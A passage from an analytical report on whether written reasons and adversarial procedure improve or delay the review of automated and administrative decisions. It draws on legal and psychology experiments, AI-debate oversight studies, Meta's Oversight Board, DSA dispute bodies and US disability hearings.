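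Writing reasons can also change people's decisions in cases that involve no bias. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four pre-registered experiments on "hard cases", in which the formal rule conflicts with a fair result. According to a research summary from Bar-Ilan University, judges who justify their decisions in writing tend to follow the formal rule more closely and rely less on their sense of what is fair.

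Whether this is an improvement depends on the rule. Suppose the regulations on Rosa's heating allowance define income as all money received in a month, with no exception for back payments. An official who only had to announce a result might allow her claim because refusing it seems absurd. If he has to write a paragraph citing the regulation, he may well refuse it. Her tribunal would then be more consistent, and some claimants would be worse off. The share of cases decided wrongly, e in the earlier condition, could rise or fall depending on whether the person counting thinks the rule or the fair result is correct.

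### Who the writer expects to answer to

Psychologists have a much larger body of work on accountability, meaning the expectation of having to justify a judgment to somebody. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews this research, focusing on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse.

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list examples of accountability both improving and impairing judgment. People who expect to justify themselves have given better-calibrated probability estimates and paid more attention to evidence against their own view. In other experiments they were more reluctant to abandon a losing investment, let nearly worthless information distract them, accepted plausible but bad arguments, or became too cautious about risk.

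The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people think more self-critically if they expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience believes, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He said that most other forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Timing also matters. In Tetlock's research, people who learned before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their views often tried to anticipate a critic's objections. When people know what the audience thinks, they can take the easier option of adopting its view.

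These conditions fit some stages of a review much better than others. The officer who reconsiders Rosa's case works for the agency that refused her. If he feels obliged to defend the refusal, requiring him to write a long letter may only make him defend it at greater length. A tribunal member has no earlier decision to protect, and if she knows from the start that Rosa and the agency will both read her reasons, she has two critics to satisfy. But if an appeal court has made its preferences plain, she may simply write what the court wants.

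Explanation requirements also take up staff time. Tetlock and Mellers report a concern that people who must account for their process waste mental effort on convincing their superiors of their rigor. They were writing about American intelligence analysts, but tribunals that fear reversal have a similar incentive. Any extra pages written to show rigor would increase handling time without improving the decision.

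Most of this evidence comes from outside the law. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) reviewed 266 experiments. Its supplement (Aleksovska, 2019) shows that the search ended with work published in 2016 and that the studies covered auditors, negotiators, managers, shoppers and academy footballers aged 10 to 12. That range makes the general lesson about audience and timing more believable, but it is also a reason not to expect a particular percentage to carry over to a benefits tribunal.

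### Opposing sides and hidden facts

In 1972 John Thibaut and his colleagues tested whether hearing two sides protects decision-makers from their own preconceptions. As Guerra and colleagues describe the design, two people presented the facts in the adversarial version and one person did so in the inquisitorial version. Decision-makers who started out biased were less influenced by that bias when they heard two presenters. The comparison is a little unfair to inquisitorial procedure, since a tribunal that investigates for itself does more than listen to one neutral speaker.

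The following year, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied how advocates search for evidence. They controlled how much of the information that participants uncovered was favourable, because the facts in real disputes rarely divide evenly. Advocates searched hardest when their early findings went against their client. This helps the client, but it can make the evidence seem more evenly balanced to the decision-maker than it really is.

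Brenner and his co-authors gave 137 students at San Jose State University six simplified legal cases and asked them to predict how a jury would vote. Students who had read only one side's arguments leaned towards that side, and they were more confident but less accurate than those who had read both. This is useful evidence for documents-only review, because the participants benefited from the second set of arguments just by reading it, without a hearing.

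Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek carried out the most informative comparison of adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in 2000. Accounts of the experiment call the party who deserved to win Mr Right and the party who deserved to lose Mr Wrong. The parties controlled all the evidence under the adversarial procedure, and a referee stayed silent until the decision. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the referee controlled the questioning and the parties were only witnesses.

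Guerra and colleagues recount that the result depended on what Mr Right knew. If only Mr Wrong knew the damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. If Mr Right had a clue about what Mr Wrong was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, was at first in the position of Mr Right without a clue. An authority able to question the credit-scoring firm would have helped her more than a right of reply. The score the firm later disclosed gave her a clue. An explanation of the model may therefore make adversarial procedure worth its cost in disputes over AI. A legislature that gave complainants a hearing but no information about the system would pay for adversarial procedure under the conditions in which it performed worse.

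Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked separately at cases in which the decisive fact never came out. Shin's model, which favoured the adversarial procedure, predicted that it would be more accurate in these cases if one party was better informed than the other, but the inquisitorial referees were more accurate. Adversarial referees were also more likely to split the disputed sum equally. Splitting can be a reasonable response to uncertainty about money, but a tribunal deciding whether to reinstate someone's account has no such middle option.

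### What the opposing sides spend

Guerra and colleagues measured cost in money rather than time. They recruited 234 students in Lausanne to play doctors and patients. A doctor first chose whether to pay for careful treatment, which reduced the chance of harming the patient. If harm occurred, the two went to trial over damages of 100 units of an experimental currency. Each chose how much to spend on the case, and the bigger spender won, except that the party in the right had a head start. This head start, which represented evidence the judge had gathered, was 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial one.

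In the version without settlement talks, each litigant spent an average of 53.1 units under the adversarial rules and 40.6 under the inquisitorial rules. A pair of adversarial litigants thus spent about 106 units fighting over 100, which strongly supports Tullock's complaint about waste. The researchers' model predicted averages of only 40 and 15, so people spent more than was rational under both systems.

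In another version, the two could settle before trial. They did so in 51.0% of adversarial disputes and 43.5% of inquisitorial ones, although this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added controls. Those who failed to settle spent even more, at 74.6 units each under the adversarial rules and 50.9 under the inquisitorial rules. Averaged over all disputes, including the settled ones, spending was roughly 73 units per adversarial dispute and 58 per inquisitorial dispute, so more settlement did not make up for the more expensive trials.

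The experiment leaves out the expense that matters most to a review body, the cost of gathering the judge's evidence. Under inquisitorial rules, that evidence gives the deserving party a head start at no cost to anyone. A real tribunal would need staff to gather it and would sometimes get it wrong. The experiment therefore supports the claim that inquisitorial procedure saves the parties money, but not that it saves money overall. Its finding that the deserving party wins more often under inquisitorial rules also follows partly from the assumption that the judge's evidence always helps that party.

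Taking sides may itself make people overspend. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, randomly assigned law students to represent one side in a classroom argument. Within 40 minutes, the students were predicting a better result for their own side, and reminding them to be neutral did not help. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes a wider version of this effect, in which an adversarial role skews how lawyers interpret evidence and what they believe. When both sides expect to win, they have less reason to settle, so a right of reply could reduce early resolutions if it encourages agencies to see complainants as opponents.

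### Feeling fairly treated

Thibaut and Walker's later book, *Procedural Justice*, covers experiments on both accuracy and perceived fairness. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed it, called it a bold attempt to determine which system serves justice better. Its best-known result is that participants, including those who had lost, tended to regard the adversarial procedure as fairer.

A procedure can feel fair and still produce wrong answers. In Block and his colleagues' experiment, Mr Right would have done better under an inquisitorial referee when he had no clue about the hidden fact, even if he would have preferred to argue his own case. Satisfying that preference could still save money if losers who feel heard are less likely to appeal. But participants in a laboratory experiment cannot appeal, so this saving remains a guess.

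### Explaining AI advice to the person who checks it

If the official who reviews Rosa's claim has an AI recommendation, adding the model's explanation may not help him notice when the recommendation is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether or not it was correct.

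In *To Trust or to Think*, also from 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried to make people think harder about AI advice. They asked 199 participants to make decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, some had to request the advice, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a problem for a manager who wants caseworkers to keep using them.

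The waiting screen closely resembles Liu's one-minute pause. Both suggest that a short delay before a person settles on an answer can have some of the benefits expected of a longer document.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a broader meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Explanations made no clear difference to performance.

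The time a model explanation adds to a review depends on how staff use it, which the duty to provide an explanation does not determine. An officer who glances at the explanation and agrees will lose only a few seconds, but he is unlikely to catch an error. Checking each stated factor against Rosa's file might take him ten minutes, but it could catch the mistake about the back payment.

### Two AI advocates and one judge

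Researchers have also tried replacing the single AI adviser with two that argue for different answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues gave two language models a story and had each defend a different answer to a question about it. A judge without access to the story then chose between the answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debaters' help. When weaker language models acted as judges, their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

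These gains are large, but the setting suited debate because one of the two answers was correct and the debaters knew the story while the judge did not. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, published later that year by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, tested a wider range of tasks with language models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser who had an equal chance of being told to defend the right or the wrong answer. Compared with no adviser, debate helped when the judge lacked information that the debaters had, but the results were mixed on tasks where the judge could see everything.

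As in Block and his colleagues' experiment, the value of hearing two sides here depends on who knows what. If a tribunal already has Rosa's payroll record, two AI advocates may add little except more text to read. They could be more useful in a dispute about a scoring system that the tribunal doesn't understand, provided that both have access to the system. If only the company's advocate has access, the tribunal faces CK's original problem again.

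Debate also costs more to run than a single adviser, since two models have to produce arguments and the judge has to read both. The computing may be cheap compared with an official's salary, but the time spent reading is not, and it recurs in every case.

### From a laboratory task to a caseload

The choice of participants can reverse a result. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) gave the same task to 31 US federal judges and 91 elite American law students. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy for a party and not with the law, while the students' decisions showed the opposite. This raises some doubt about the evidence on opposing sides, since students took part in Guerra and Brenner's experiments, and it makes Liu's small samples of real judges more valuable than their size suggests.

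Even a well-measured time is hard to apply to a caseload. Liu's judges took 116 seconds, or 56%, longer when they wrote first. The invented review body in the queueing example receives 8 cases a day and spends 48 minutes on each. If writing adds 116 seconds to every case, the average elapsed time rises from half a day to a little over 0.6 days. If it adds 56%, capacity drops to 6.4 cases a day and the backlog grows without limit. The experiment is compatible with both outcomes because nobody knows whether writing time is fixed or grows with the size of the case, though a full statement of reasons on a thick file would certainly take more than two minutes.

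Tired officials with 300 open cases may also write differently from judges who have two short cases and no backlog. The officials have an incentive to reuse paragraphs, and if they often do so, laboratory studies of a single decision will tend to overstate the benefit of writing reasons.

Lawyers can increase or reduce cost and delay. The litigants in Guerra and colleagues' experiment chose a single sum to spend, whereas a lawyer who charges by the hour can request documents, ask for extensions and answer each reply with another. But a good lawyer can also tell a client to drop a hopeless case, or direct the tribunal to the one fact that matters.

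These experiments involve almost no waiting. In a laboratory, the other side is in the same room or at the next screen and can answer an argument at once. The results therefore don't include the weeks that a real review body allows for replies, although that delay could easily be the largest effect of adversarial procedure on a case like Rosa's.

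## Records of the bodies that review social media decisions

The bodies that review social media decisions have to wait for replies, and some of them publish how long their cases take. They also provide the closest evidence from practice on disputes over AI decisions, because large platforms rely heavily on automated moderation, as *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues describes. The comparison is imperfect because human moderators made some of the disputed decisions, and the published figures do not separate these from the automated ones.

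Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds the Oversight Board, which picks a few dozen important cases a year and explains its decisions at length. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) also lets users challenge moderation decisions before independent dispute settlement bodies, the busiest of which decide thousands of cases a year.

### Three tracks at the Oversight Board

A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals has 15 days to appeal to the Oversight Board. Under the Board's *Bylaws*, a committee then has up to 90 days to select the case, and the Board aims to decide it within 90 days of announcing the selection. Meta has about seven days to carry out the decision. A user may therefore wait six months even when the case runs on schedule.

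A standard case goes to a panel of five members, at least one of them from the region that the post mainly affects. The panel reads a statement from the user, and a case history and policy rationale from Meta. It can also question Meta, consult outside experts and ask advocacy groups for briefs. The panel deliberates in private, then drafts a decision with its rationale, recommendations and any dissent. The whole Board reviews the draft and can send the case to a new panel. Meta gets about three days to check the text for personal data.

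Meta's Oversight Board reviews cases on documents alone and gives very full reasons, but the process is not properly adversarial because users argue that Meta was wrong without having read its rationale. Under the bylaws, Meta's rationale will be shared with them only once that is technically feasible.

| Track | When the Board uses it | Time limit | What the Board leaves out | Decisions in 2024 |
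|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Important or difficult cases | Aims for 90 days after announcing the case | Nothing | 32 |
| Expedited | Urgent consequences offline | 30 days at most | The full-Board vote and, if it chooses, the user's statement | 2 |
| Summary | Meta has already reversed its decision | Set by the co-chairs | The full-Board vote and any papers the panel doesn't need | 31 |

The Board gets from 90 days to 30 mainly by giving up participation and internal checking, but an expedited panel still explains its decision. This is some evidence of which steps the Board considers slow, although the bylaws set targets and do not record how long each step takes.

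The summary track is unusual because, as the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains, the Board analyses Meta's original decision after Meta has reversed it. Nearly half of the Board's decisions in 2024 explained mistakes that Meta had already corrected. These explanations can help other users and show Meta what went wrong, but the user who complained needed only the correction.

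The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* lists 558,235 appeals that year, 33% more than in 2023, and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Under the bylaws, everyone else should receive a notice that the Board has not selected their case. A review body can write long reasons if it does so this rarely, so the Board's record is a poor guide to what full reasons would cost a tribunal that must answer everyone who appeals.

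The annual report gives no durations, so readers cannot tell from it how often the Board meets its 90-day aim. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) measures the Board's 2025 output mainly by its recommendations. Meta had answered 326 recommendations since the Board began. Turner also reports that the Board had taken up its first review of how Meta disables accounts.

### What one of its decisions costs

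Meta pays for the Board through a trust. Under the bylaws, it funds the trust upfront for at least six years and cannot take the money back. The trust passes money to a company that employs the staff and pays the members, and the company's managers approve a budget each year. In 2024 Meta confirmed a further $30 million, which the annual report describes as topping up the trust so that the Board has funding through 2027.

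The $30 million adds to money already in the trust and has to last for several years. If the Board spends all of it between the start of 2025 and the end of 2027, its costs will average $10 million a year, or more if it also draws on older funds.

Dividing $10 million by the 65 decisions of 2024 gives about $154,000 per decision. Dividing the full $30 million by 65, as if it were one year's spending, gives about $460,000. If the 31 summary decisions are assumed to cost almost nothing, $10 million works out to about $294,000 for each of the other 34. Since staff have to sift all the appeals, one could also divide $10 million by 558,235, which gives about $18 per appeal.

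None of these figures is the cost of explaining a decision. The Board's money also paid for 48 recommendations, an advisory opinion on an Arabic term often translated as "martyr", two white papers and a data team that checks whether Meta keeps its promises. Much of this spending would continue if the Board decided ten fewer cases. The committee chooses cases for their importance, so the average Board case is far harder than the average complaint. The quotient also excludes Meta's own costs, although the bylaws require the company to provide case managers, policy staff, lawyers and engineers.

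The recommendations matter most here because through them a single explained decision can affect people who never complained. After a case about gang violence in Haiti, the Board urged Meta to respond more quickly to reports from its network of non-governmental organisations and researchers. Meta resolved 69% of these reports within five days in the second quarter of 2022 and 81% two years later, when it received four times as much content. Another recommendation led Meta to let first-time offenders take a short educational exercise instead of receiving a strike. Over three months in 2025, nearly 3 million people started the exercise, and more than 80% of them finished it.

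Meta might have made some of these changes anyway, and both sets of figures come from organisations with an interest in the Board's success. But the figures fit Kaplow's point that a ruling is worth much more if it changes later decisions. A cost per decision counts the Haiti ruling the same as a two-page note about a post Meta had already restored.

### The bodies under Article 21

Article 21 of the DSA is meant for ordinary disputes. Users can take a case to a certified body if a platform has removed their post or if they want it to remove someone else's. Eder and colleagues count nine such bodies in eight EU countries. The service is free to users, apart from a nominal fee in Hungary. The bodies should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in exceptional cases. Their decisions do not bind the platforms, which only have to engage with them in good faith.

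Appeals Centre Europe, based in Ireland, has published the most detailed figures. The Centre examines whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. In March 2025, a user in Poland complained that Facebook had removed a picture of a man checking himself for testicular cancer. The Centre found that Meta's nudity rules make an exception for self-examination and recommended restoring the picture with a warning screen. A couple of sentences describing the picture and the exception would be a good statement of reasons.

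In a case like that, the Centre first checks that the dispute falls within its remit, then asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. When the complaint is about a post that is still online, the Centre can instead review the post through the user's link.

Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for that year shows 10,285 decisions:

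- 7,378 default decisions for the user (72%)
- 1,714 decisions against the platform after reviewing the content (17%)
- 1,193 decisions for the platform after reviewing the content (12%)

Platforms lost 59% of the cases in which the Centre saw the content. They lost 88% of all cases, but most of those losses show only that the platform did not send what the Centre had asked for.

### Did waiting times really fall to 19 days?

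The Centre took an average of 65 days to reach these decisions. Its chief executive, Thomas Hughes, had earlier told Jahangir that the average had fallen from about 115 days to 19, and that he thought it could reach single digits (*What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, 2025).

The numbers come from Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers November 2024 to August 2025 and groups disputes by the month they arrived. If its averages include only decisions made by the end of August, as its totals do, the averages for the most recent months can include only disputes that were decided quickly.

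| Month the dispute arrived (2025) | Average time to decision | Longest time possible by 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| February | 94 days | 211 days |
| April | 68 days | 152 days |
| June | 50 days | 91 days |
| July | 35 days | 61 days |
| August | 19 days | 30 days |

A dispute that arrived in August and took 80 days to resolve would not have appeared in the August average. The drop between February and May probably reflects a real improvement, since nearly all of those cases had time to finish. The final part of the drop is much less reliable, and the later average of 65 days suggests it did not last.

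The 19-day figure covers disputes that the Centre both received and decided in August. The Centre waits 30 days before issuing a default decision, so in nearly all of these disputes the platform must have sent the content promptly. The Centre reviewed the content and issued its decision in less than three weeks. These disputes may have been easier than average, but they show that a review with reasons does not have to take two months.

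### Missing content and written reasons

The Centre does not say how much of the 65 days it spends on each stage, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Default decisions made up 72% of the total. If each followed a wait of at least 30 days for missing content, these waits added about 22 days to the overall average, or at least a third of the elapsed time.

According to the Centre, disputes take between two weeks and three months, and the overall average was 65 days. Even if every case in which the Centre reviewed the content had taken the full three months, the default decisions would have averaged about 55 days. If the reviewed cases had taken only 19 days, the default decisions would have averaged 83. Default decisions, in which nobody assessed the content or had to explain an assessment of it, therefore took on average at least 25 days longer than the 30-day wait.

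Some of that time presumably went on checking eligibility and corresponding with platforms. Some was probably spent waiting in a queue, since the Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Writing explanations for other cases could have lengthened the wait by keeping staff busy, as the queueing model describes. The published figures cannot rule this out.

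If an employee spent a full working day writing the reasons in each of the 2,907 reviewed cases, which is a generous estimate, the average elapsed time across all decisions would rise by less than a third of a day, not counting any effect on the queue. The work would occupy about 13 people full time for a year. For a body like this one, giving reasons mainly adds to salary costs, and it causes delay only if the body hires too few people.

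Hughes also blames the exchange of information for most of the remaining delay. He told Jahangir that getting below ten days would require compliance from platforms, more automated data transfer, and better information from users. He has a reason to blame the platforms, but other bodies report similar trouble. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, made 66% of its decisions on restricted content without the information it needed for a full review, according to Eder and colleagues. Austria's RTR said a complicated process for connecting with platforms had hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. In Hungary, the dispute body and the main platform in its caseload built a dedicated system for submitting cases, but the system had technical problems all year.

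### Why the content does not arrive

Account suspensions cause most of the default decisions. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but by March 2026 it had received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes. Some platforms replied that they could not find the post. Others sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile.

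This matters for AI decisions beyond social media. A platform that cannot find the post that led to a suspension can hardly explain the suspension, even with a long deadline. Its systems would have to record which evidence led to each penalty when they impose it. This would add to the platform's engineering costs but save time at every later stage of a dispute.

Other refusals are deliberate. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that by August 2025 the Centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes because YouTube had sent it no content. YouTube objected that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data. Hughes called this misleading and told Jahangir that the Centre complied with EU data protection law. He said it had reached agreements with Meta, TikTok and Pinterest in far less time than the year it had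 spent talking to YouTube.

The objection has some merit, since a suspended account may involve private details about people who never complained. But the Centre and YouTube have since signed a data-sharing agreement, so the problem could evidently be solved. YouTube still says that comments fall outside the DSA.

Default decisions prevent a platform from winning by not responding, but they often do little for users. The platform can ignore a non-binding decision, and users still don't know whether their suspension was justified. The Centre says it hears from frustrated users every week. Putting the burden of proof on a company works only if losing has consequences for it, and a platform may face no more than a fee after a default decision.

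Platforms do not always comply even when a body has reviewed the content. Three civil society groups sent the Centre reports of hateful posts, and it decided more than 1,000 of these cases after reviewing the content. It found against the platforms in 68% of them but knew of only a handful in which the platform had carried out the decision. At User Rights, the final outcome matched the body's view in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta's platforms. Such large differences between companies make it hard to detect whether the quality of the reasons affects compliance.

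### Missed deadlines

HateAid, a German organisation that supports people facing online abuse, tested the system by sending 50 cases to four dispute bodies between October 2024 and July 2025. Its *Rights without reach* (2025) reports that half of the cases had no decision after at least 90 days, and seven had been open for more than 180.

Two bodies accounted for almost all of the undecided cases. ADROIT in Malta decided none of its 11 cases, and RTR in Austria decided one of 14. HateAid sent only two cases to Appeals Centre Europe, which does not assess whether content is illegal. By subtraction, User Rights decided about 22 of its 23 cases, and HateAid praised it for giving detailed and transparent reasons.

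In this small test, the body with the fullest explanations was also one of the more dependable, which counts against the idea that giving reasons makes these bodies late. The comparison is unfair, however, because HateAid does not regard its cases as representative, and ADROIT and RTR accept disputes about every platform, including X, which User Rights did not cover. RTR also took more than five months to forward one complaint to X, a delay unrelated to writing explanations or waiting for a reply.

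HateAid also received too little explanation in one case. Appeals Centre Europe rejected its complaint without giving further reasons, and HateAid had to guess that it had applied to the wrong kind of body. One sentence of explanation would have settled this. A complainant who guesses wrong may refile the same case, which someone then has to process again.

Complaints to regulators moved slowly too. HateAid sent seven, mostly to the German regulator, and in several cases waited six or seven months to learn that the regulator had passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart. The German regulator had 24 employees for all its DSA work.

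These results reached the European Parliament in January 2026, when Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, asked the European Commission whether it would set minimum standards for the dispute bodies' time limits and for how they justify decisions. If the main problem is missing content and unforwarded complaints, a body could meet both standards at once. Eder and colleagues report that handling times have improved over the past year and are often below 90 days.

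### Corrections before anyone has to rule

User Rights shares the complainant's explanation with the platform at the start of a case and asks it to reconsider its decision. It resolved 35.8% of its completed cases early this way. The rate was about 2% at one platform and more than half at another, so the procedure works only where a platform is willing to use it. A smaller dispute body, CEAH, resolved 16 of its 165 concluded cases this way.

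This uses one part of adversarial procedure, in which the platform hears the other side. It adds a little elapsed time, but the review body may avoid nearly all the handling time of a decision. A platform might give in just because defending a case is a nuisance, especially if the complaint asks it to remove somebody else's post. The published rates do not show how many of the concessions were correct.

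The companies themselves resolve far more disputes early. The DSA requires platforms to run their own complaint systems, which users can try before going to an outside body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through these systems and that platforms reversed about 30% of them.

In the second half of 2025, very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed outcomes. Maynard calculated this figure from the companies' official reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a post on his personal blog. In the same period, users took 14,989 disputes to outside bodies under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that the platforms decided. A small improvement in internal complaint handling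 would therefore correct more errors than all the Article 21 bodies combined.

YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints, TikTok in 46.2% and the clothing retailer SHEIN in 93.5%. A high rate may mean that a company listens to complaints, but it may also mean that its first decisions are careless. If a company removes listings automatically and restores almost all of them on request, its complaint system is very efficient by one measure, but sellers have to find the mistakes themselves, and the listings of those who do not complain stay down.

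Platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes that outside bodies decided in that period. Maynard suggests that the cases that reach this stage may be stronger, or that platforms may judge themselves too generously. Default decisions, which Appeals Centre Europe began issuing in August 2025, are a third likely reason, because they would raise the platforms' losses even if internal reviewers had been right every time.

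A faster answer from a company can also be a worse one for the complainant. HateAid submitted 134 internal complaints about posts that its lawyers considered illegal. In 2024 Facebook took more than a week to answer half of them, and 37.5% succeeded. In 2025 it answered 94% within three days, and 6% succeeded. Haste may not be the reason for the drop, because Meta also relaxed its content rules in January 2025, and X reversed its decision in 21% of the complaints it received that year while answering most within an hour. There were too few cases to support a broader conclusion.

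### Who pays the Article 21 bodies

Appeals Centre Europe started with a one-off grant from the Oversight Board's trust. It charges platforms a fee for each dispute it decides, set to cover the cost of resolving disputes, and users pay nothing. Platforms also pay for cases at User Rights. Neither the Centre's latest report nor Eder and colleagues state how much platforms pay, so there is no reliable cost per decision to compare with the Oversight Board's.

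The fee arrangement affects how much explanation a body will supply. A body that receives the same fee for a default decision as for a full review earns more per hour from the default. A platform might also spend less by paying for a default decision than by searching for an old post. Charging platforms more when they withhold content would discourage them from doing so, and charging less for an early resolution would encourage them to look at complaints promptly.

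The fees also have to cover work that never leads to a decision. About half of the disputes at Appeals Centre Europe were ineligible, as were 4,281 of the 8,749 cases that User Rights received. Around half of those 4,281 cases fell outside Article 21. Staff have to read each ineligible complaint closely enough to reject it. Platforms could reduce this work by telling users more clearly where they can complain and about what, which would not require shorter reasons in decisions.

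### Do reasons help platforms correct their errors?

Eder and colleagues argue that platforms should welcome well-reasoned decisions. A company can use them to find rules that its moderators apply inconsistently, adjust the thresholds of its automated systems and retrain staff. It should then face fewer disputes and pay fewer fees. They say the explanation also helps users decide whether to go to court.

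Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. Both employers would gain if platforms took outside decisions more seriously. The argument is still plausible, because engineers can't learn what to fix from a default decision, but they can see from the cancer picture that their system overlooks a particular exception.

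The records do not yet show platforms learning in this way. In its first report, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 65% of the cases it reviewed about restricted goods and services, such as prescription drugs. In its second report, it disagreed with 65% of their decisions to remove content under the same rules. The two reporting periods overlap by five months and the second figure is based on only 100 cases, so these figures could miss an improvement. Comparing complaints about one rule before and after a body had explained the same mistake several times would make an improvement easier to see.

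Platforms could also explain more before a dispute begins. The DSA requires them to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content. The German regulator's investigations in 2025 focused mainly on poor implementation of that duty and of the duties to handle reports and complaints (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). If a user receives only a generic message, the outside body has to work out what the platform should have told the user at the start.

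Some of the work of writing reasons has to be done only once. Platforms often change their rules, and a reviewer has to cite the version that applied when the user complained. Open Terms Archive's *User Rights* collection now records 36 sets of terms from six services and checks for changes twice a day, so User Rights doesn't have to search for the right version. Appeals Centre Europe has rewritten its decision templates in less technical language.

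The Centre plans to make its decisions both faster and more detailed. If it succeeds, that will be evidence that more explanation need not mean more delay, unless the platforms' supply of content also improves. The Centre is pressing them to send more, so separating the two effects would require figures for each stage of a case.

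## Before-and-after evidence from other tribunals

The Article 21 bodies are too new to have worked under two sets of rules on reasons. Some older systems have, and their records show what happened to delays and appeals afterwards. The United States added an opponent to some disability hearings in 1982 and began dropping written opinions from immigration appeals in 1999. Humans made the decisions in both systems, so they are only indirect comparisons for disputes about AI. Hungary's automated decisions, dating from 2017, are closer to the subject, but there are far fewer figures on them.

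Other things changed along with each reform.

| Reform | Before | After | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disability hearings, 1982–86 | The judge gathered the evidence, and nobody opposed the claimant | A government representative prepared the file and often attended the hearing | More cases, new rulings, new office equipment, staff changing jobs |
| US immigration appeals, 1999 and 2002 | Panels of three reviewed most appeals | One member could, and later had to, confirm many decisions without an opinion | More staff at first, then fewer board positions and a narrower review of the facts |
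| Hungary's automated decisions, from 2017 | An official decided the case | A program applies fixed rules and fills in a template | Most challenges go straight to court |

### A government opponent at disability hearings

Americans who are denied disability benefits by the Social Security Administration can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works within the agency but is supposed to decide independently. The judge has to help the claimant assemble evidence, look after the government's interests and rule on the claim. In October 1982 the agency began testing an alternative to this inquisitorial procedure in five hearing offices.

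A government representative now saw each file first. He requested missing medical evidence and passed the case to a judge once it was ready. If the claimant had a lawyer or other representative, the government representative also attended the hearing and could act as a party to it. He could recommend an award without a hearing, and he could ask the agency's Appeals Council to re-examine an award he disagreed with. The agency hoped these changes would make decisions faster as well as better.

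Bloch, Lubbers and Verkuil studied these hearings and reported the agency's interim results for 15,552 cases. Representatives gathered evidence before the hearing in 60.7% of cases, and judges did so in 2%. The representatives also recommended an immediate award in 7% of cases, and judges agreed with about nine in ten of those recommendations. An opponent can therefore save some work by conceding, as platforms do when User Rights asks them to reconsider.

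The average case took 178 days from the request for a hearing to the decision. The agency also published an average for each stage:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the request until the file reached the representative's office | 49 |
| Preparation by the representative | 12 |
| From assignment to a judge until the hearing | 59 |
| From the hearing until the decision | 68 |

(The stages add up to 188 days, presumably because the overall average includes cases that never had a hearing.) The representative's own stage was by far the shortest. But other people have to read an opponent's evidence and answer his arguments, and any time this added would appear in the later stages. Without a comparable figure for the same offices before 1982, we can't tell from the 178-day average whether the trial slowed cases down.

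Hearings averaged 53 minutes when the claimant had a representative and the government's representative attended, compared with 39 minutes when neither was there. The 14-minute difference reflects the combined effect of both representatives. The claimant's side submitted further evidence in 80% of these hearings, compared with 2.6% for the government, and made 85.2% of the requests for a postponement, compared with the government's 2.3%. Most of the added time may therefore have come from claimants' lawyers who would have attended anyway.

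The trial may have reduced the number of cases that later went to court. Claimants in the trial took 27% of final refusals to court, compared with about 32% nationally. If the trial caused the whole difference, it prevented about 50 court cases for every 1,000 final refusals. But the trial figure covers only a handful of offices over less than two years, and claimants in those places may already have gone to court less often than the national average before the trial began.

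The representatives also created a new kind of appeal by referring 10.2% of awards to the Appeals Council. The Council took up nearly half of these referrals, so roughly one successful claimant in twenty had to defend the award again. By comparison, it granted only 6.7% of claimants' requests for review.

### What the judge saw in Kingsport

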